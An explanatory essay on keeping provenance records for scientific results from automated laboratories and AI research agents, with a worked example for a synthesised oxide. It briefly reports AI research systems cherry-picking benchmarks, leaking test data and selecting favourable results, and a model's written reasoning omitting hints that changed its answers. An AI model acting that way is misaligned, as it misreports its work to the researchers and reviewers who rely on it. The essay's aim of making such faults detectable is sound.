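The provenance of a result is the record of what it was made from, how it was made, and who or what made it. This record has several parts, and each missing part leaves the reader with a different doubt.

Most basically, a reader needs to be able to check that the measurement came from the right sample. Kalinin, Slautin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond FAIR Data*, tried to reconstruct how people had used an atomic force microscope, which examines surfaces with a very fine tip, from the files it had saved since 2023. They could link only about 20 per cent of the roughly 118,000 records to a particular material, so an apparent trend over the years might only reflect a change of sample. They also point out that heating or cleaning a specimen changes its state, so the record needs to include the specimen's history as well as its name.

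That history should contain evidence that each step took place. An entry in a robot's log for dispensing 100 microlitres may mean only that the software sent the command. A reading of the liquid from a balance or flow sensor is better evidence, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes.

A reader also needs to know which instrument made the measurement, how it was set up, and when it was last calibrated. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), calibration certificates, reference standards and their periods of validity let a reader distinguish an instrument's offset from a real effect. OPERA's preprint did not give the date when the delay through its fibre was measured, and that delay had changed. The microscope archive did not record which tip was used. Kalinin and colleagues looked for jumps of at least 25 per cent in the calibration values and found 359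 possible tip changes. Some of these may have been recalibrations of the same tip, and a swap between nearly identical tips would have gone undetected.

Readers need the raw data to check whether a reported number is what the instrument recorded. Penkov and Shen (2026), in *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*, compared 26 numbers typed into their laboratory's notebook with the instrument files attached to the same studies. Thirteen matched the values that software extracted from the files, four differed, and nine had no counterpart. For one coating, the notebook listed a hardness of 14.1 gigapascals, but the file gave 8.97. Nobody could tell from the database whether someone had changed the file, the extraction software had changed, or the person entering the number had selected a different dent in the coating. Another coating's thickness was stored as 319.4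 metres, presumably meant as nanometres.

Code shows how the raw data became the reported figure, but only if it still runs. Penkov and Shen cite a survey in which only 1,203 of 10,388 biomedical notebooks (files that mix code with text) ran without errors, even though the surveyors could install the software these notebooks required. In another survey, 12 per cent of the R scripts in a public archive ran. The usual obstacles were missing files, changed software libraries and folder names that existed only on the author's computer. A reader who has the code without its environment can see what it was meant to do, but may not be able to check whether it produces the reported figure.

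A reader also needs every analysis the researchers tried, including those they discarded, for the same reason that she needs to know their stopping plan. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two AI systems that carry out research and write papers about it. Mo reports that the systems could choose favourable benchmarks, let test data leak into training, misuse measures of success, or pick the best result afterwards. These faults were easy to miss in the finished papers, and finding them required the logs and code. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) covers 24 AI research systems. Code had been released for 83 per cent of them, but only 38 per cent had either logs of their runs or random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, available.

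Laboratories also lose records of failed attempts. In a typical substantial session in the microscope archive, saved measurements took up 47 per cent of the time. The rest included tuning, rejected scans and recovery from errors, most of which left no file.

When an AI model made some of the choices, a reader may wonder whether it recalled the answer from its training, found it in a document or got it from the prompt. Mo asks researchers to state the model's name and version, the date of access, the prompts and the settings. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap led from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, adds the sources the model retrieved, its estimates of uncertainty and the hardware it ran on. Without these records, outsiders cannot tell how much help Claude had in finding Anthropic's enzyme system.

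The record should include each approval, correction and change of plan that people made during the run, and when they made it. If people step in only when a run is going badly, the success rate reflects their work as well as the machine's, and a reader who sees only the final list of successes will credit the machine with all of it.

Finally, each claim has to be linked to its own evidence, because AI models that read papers in bulk may not be able to rebuild these links reliably later. *VerifiedLab* (Yao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on papers about perovskite solar cells. The best recovered most of the information but often attached a value to the wrong device or processing step. All the models had trouble with the same kinds of information, so agreement between two of them would be weak confirmation.

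AI agents are not necessarily worse than people at recording where numbers come from. In two studies that software recorded in Penkov and Shen's notebook, the text gave a source file for every reported number, and every number Penkov and Shen spot-checked was correct. But the agents had put none of their results in the table where other software could check them. The notebook now stores a source for each value, along with the version of the software that extracted it or the formula that produced it. A program periodically extracts the values again and flags any that have changed.

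### Standards and rules

Several standards already cover parts of this record. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published one called PROV in 2013. It describes the history of a result in terms of entities, activities and agents. The chemist's three readings are an entity, and so is their average. The calculation is an activity that used the readings and generated the average, and the chemist is the agent responsible for it. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026), which proposes a version for robotic laboratories, notes that PROV also has rules for when a record is valid, including some about the order of events. If the chemist's record placed the calculation an hour before the readings, a program could reject it.

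A program could not reject a record of made-up readings if the times were in order. PROV also has no standard relation for one thing being evidence for another. The average derives from the readings, and a sentence in a draft may derive from an earlier draft, but neither fact shows that the sentence is well supported.

RO-Crate packages a collection of files with an extra file that both people and programs can read. This file lists the contents and describes the authors, the software and how everything is connected. The description stays with the data when someone copies the crate elsewhere. Researchers can include a PROV history in a crate, but a valid crate may still lack the raw data.

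The rules for drugs go further because the law enforces them. In the United States, a regulation called Part 11, in force since 1997, covers electronic records that drug companies must keep. Their computers must log when anyone creates, changes or deletes a record, and a change must not hide the earlier entry. An electronic signature must show who signed, when, and whether the person was approving the record, reviewing it or taking responsibility for it. Penkov and Shen's notebook logs the time of every change but does not keep the number that someone replaced.

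Drug regulators rely on more than records. Inspectors can visit the factory, and manufacturers generally have to keep reserve samples from each batch until after its expiry date, so the drug itself can be tested if the records are in doubt.

### Three ways to organise the evidence

In 2026 a group at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, proposed a format for the work of AI agents. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, start from the complaint that ordinary logs list events, such as each call to a model, while a reviewer wants to know what supports a particular sentence. (By "artifact" they mean any object the research produces, not a spurious effect.)

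Their format gives an identifier to every object that matters, including samples, programs, measurements, drafts and individual claims. An operation is an event that makes new objects from old ones, and the operations together show each object's lineage. An evaluation is a judgement on one object, recorded with the evaluator's name and version. The log also includes human instructions and decisions to keep or discard something. New entries never overwrite old ones, so if a later check contradicts an earlier one, both remain. Every claim in the final report must be linked to evidence or a failed check, or be labelled as unsupported.

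In the group's main example, an AI agent writes that a new method improves accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, but the experiment's log shows a smaller gain or none. In a shorter version, the fourth draft of a paper reports a score of 87.4. An operation extracts the sentence as claim 23 and links it to the results of run 7. A checking program finds 84.7 there and marks the claim as failed. A reviewer can then retrieve all failed claims and follow the links back to the draft and the results, whereas in an ordinary log the sentence would be somewhere in one of hundreds of model outputs.

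The check compares a sentence with a file, so it would not catch a mistake in the file. If run 7 had tested the method on its own training data, a draft that reported 84.7 would pass, though the score would mean little. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a log can accurately record a bad test.

Mo's broader proposal is that tools save all prompts, outputs, times and settings by default, with links between data, analyses and conclusions. These records would help answer doubts that nobody has thought of yet, but keeping them takes storage, may expose private data, and could burden small research groups. She therefore suggests that programs check everything, people check a random sample plus anything suspicious, and only high-stakes claims get full review.

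Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" of the argument beside each paper. This would be a graph linking claims, evidence and assumptions by relations such as "supports" and "contradicts". The idea comes from the Lean community, where mathematicians divide long proofs into small statements that different people can formalise. A reviewer could examine one claim with its supports and attach an objection at that point in the graph. A program warns if an author has marked a claim as supported but linked nothing to it. The author lays out the argument once, so that every reader doesn't have to reconstruct it from prose.

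A laboratory has to keep a log of discarded runs during the work, because nobody can recreate it afterwards. Researchers can draw a blueprint after the work is over, and Ma expects most early ones to be made that way. Such a blueprint is a well-organised version of the authors' own account, and a reader can't see from it what they left out. If a laboratory can keep only one of these records at first, it should keep the log, because the laboratory or its critics can add the blueprint's links later. The Argonne format is a compromise in which most objects get only an identifier and a hash (a kind of fingerprint for files), and selected claims get full links to their evidence.

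None of this has been tested much. Ma calls it a hypothesis that blueprints save reviewers work, and the Argonne group suggests timing reviewers with and without its records to find out whether the records help.

### The record for one compound

Suppose an automated laboratory claims to have made Mg₃NiO₄, with its magnesium and nickel atoms in a regular order, by heating magnesium oxide with nickel oxide. A chemist assessing the claim would want the following.

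| What the laboratory keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Batch numbers and storage history of both oxides | Were the ingredients pure and dry? |
| Balance readings for each powder | Did the mixture contain three magnesium atoms for each nickel atom? |
| Readings from a temperature sensor near the sample | How hot did the powder get, and for how long? |
| A code on the vial, scanned at every step | Did the powder in the X-ray instrument come from this furnace run? |
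| X-ray wavelength, range of angles, counting time and a pattern from a reference material | Could the instrument have detected the peak that shows order? |
| Unprocessed X-ray counts | Did smoothing or background subtraction remove or create a peak? |
| Every structure the software fitted, with the quality of each fit | Did it try the disordered structure, and how well did that fit? |
| The software's version and training data | Had it already seen this compound? |
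| A log of what people did | Did anyone regrind the powder or change the recipe? |
| The rule for calling a compound new, and the databases searched | New compared with what? |
| The rest of the powder | Can another laboratory test it by a different method? |

To make one gram, the robot must weigh out 0.618 grams of magnesium oxide and 0.382 grams of nickel oxide. If a clogged dispenser delivered only 0.300 grams of the nickel oxide, nickel would make up about 21 per cent of the metal atoms instead of 25. The list of commands would still give 0.382 grams, but the balance reading would show the shortfall. The X-ray data would also show it, but only faintly, because the crystal's repeating unit would be just about 0.002 ångströms larger.

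The X-ray settings matter just as much. With the common wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, the peak that shows order should be at 21.1°, so a scan that began at 25° would have missed it. Calibration affects the estimate of composition. One strong peak is at 42.87° for pure magnesium oxide and at 42.99° when a quarter of the metal atoms are nickel. If the detector read a tenth of a degree too high, someone who relied on that peak alone would conclude that about 21 per cent of the metal atoms in pure magnesium oxide were nickel. A pattern from a reference material would reveal the offset.

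Even with good answers to all these questions, people could still disagree about what the laboratory had achieved. As *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) points out, physical evidence alone does not settle whether the justified claim is that a synthesis worked, that a new phase exists, or that a general rule holds. In a similar example from the Argonne group, a claim of novelty is linked to the sample, the protocol, the diffraction file, the rule for novelty and the reference set. If the claim turns out to be wrong, these links help people trace the error to the measurement, its interpretation or the comparison with known compounds.

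### Doubts that a record cannot settle

Laboratories can use hashes to detect changes to their files. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different hash, and with a good method, nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. If every log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, nobody can alter an old entry without changing all the later ones. An outside organisation that stores the latest hash with a date can then show that the laboratory has not rewritten those entries since that date.

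A hash gives no information about what happened before the program calculated it. Schön could have hashed his invented curves on the day he drew them. A robot can scan the code on a vial, store the time and hash the entry even if someone has already put the wrong powder in the vial.

Errors are more likely to be caught when several instruments record the same step independently. The wrong powder would probably give the wrong X-ray pattern, and a forger would have to invent weights, temperatures and a pattern that all agreed. For this reason, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues want high-stakes actions checked against measurements that the AI agent does not control. They also distinguish whether a workflow ran correctly from whether its result matches physical reality, which ultimately only measurement can establish.

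A model's written reasoning is weak evidence of how it reached a conclusion. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models questions that included hints to the answers. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Later models may mention such hints more often, but a reader can't assume they do. Logs kept by the tools a model uses are better evidence. For example, a database's log can show that an agent looked up a paper, whatever the agent wrote about its reasoning.

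Readers often don't need to know how a model produced a claim. Mo borrows the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between discovering a claim and justifying it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the structure of benzene came to him in a dream, and other chemists could accept the structure without considering how he thought of it. Similarly, the evidence that a powder is Mg₃NiO₄ does not depend on why the software selected the recipe. The model's history matters when the claim is about the model, such as a claim that it worked unaided, and when the model also selected which results to report.

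A company may change or withdraw a hosted model. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, which researchers had used in many papers. After they protested, the company let them apply to keep using it. Mo asks companies to keep fixed versions available, and Ferreira da Silva and colleagues favour models whose weights anyone can download and store. If a model disappears, readers can still check the conclusions people drew from its saved outputs, but they can't ask it new questions or find out how often it would have given a different answer.

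A record can fail simply because nobody reads it. Yin and colleagues worry that such records will become another thing reviewers ignore, and reviewers already have little time. Ma cites a report that AI had generated 21 per cent of the reviews for one major AI conference. AI could read the records too, but then someone has to check the AI. A second model may not catch the first one's errors, because Yao and colleagues found that different models tend to fail on the same details.

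A reviewer can check a sample of claims instead of reading everything. Suppose 10 of a report's 100 claims lack support. If she picks five at random and traces them to their evidence, she has a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one unsupported claim. If she traces 20, the chance is 90 per cent. Sampling works well for common faults but is a poor way to find a single false claim on which everything else depends, so she should always trace the central claims.

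### Records or replications

Some of the money for keeping records could pay for replications instead. The argument for this is strong because every item in the record comes from the laboratory whose claim is in doubt. A second laboratory that buys its own ingredients and makes its own measurements doesn't need to know what was in the first laboratory's vial. It can catch contamination, a faulty sensor or a fraud that no log would reveal. Ma considers a related objection to blueprints, that only reproducing the work can really show whether a claim is valid.

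Cost is the main difficulty in verifying empirical claims. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect the cost of generating hypotheses to approach zero while physical tests remain expensive. They cite an estimate of $2.6 billion for bringing a new drug to market. If laboratories can't afford to test every new claim once, they can't afford to test every claim twice. Records help them choose which claims to retest. A claim that isn't linked to its evidence, or that its evidence contradicts, needs correcting before anyone pays to test it again.

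Ma argues that many known failures of AI-written papers, such as invented citations, are problems with the support for a claim, which a reader can find without running an experiment. Replication also depends on records. The organisers of the cancer project needed more than the published papers, and explaining a failed replication requires details of both experiments.

Whether money is better spent on replication or on detailed records depends on the claim. For a claim like the 26-fold gain in enzyme activity, a replication is fairly cheap and worth more than a long log. A clinical trial that took years, or a claim that an AI system found something without help, may never be closely replicated, so readers have to rely much more on the original record. For a new material, keeping some of the powder is often the best use of money, if it is stable. Another laboratory can examine it with neutrons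 years later, without the original robot or model, and compare its composition with the weights recorded in the log.
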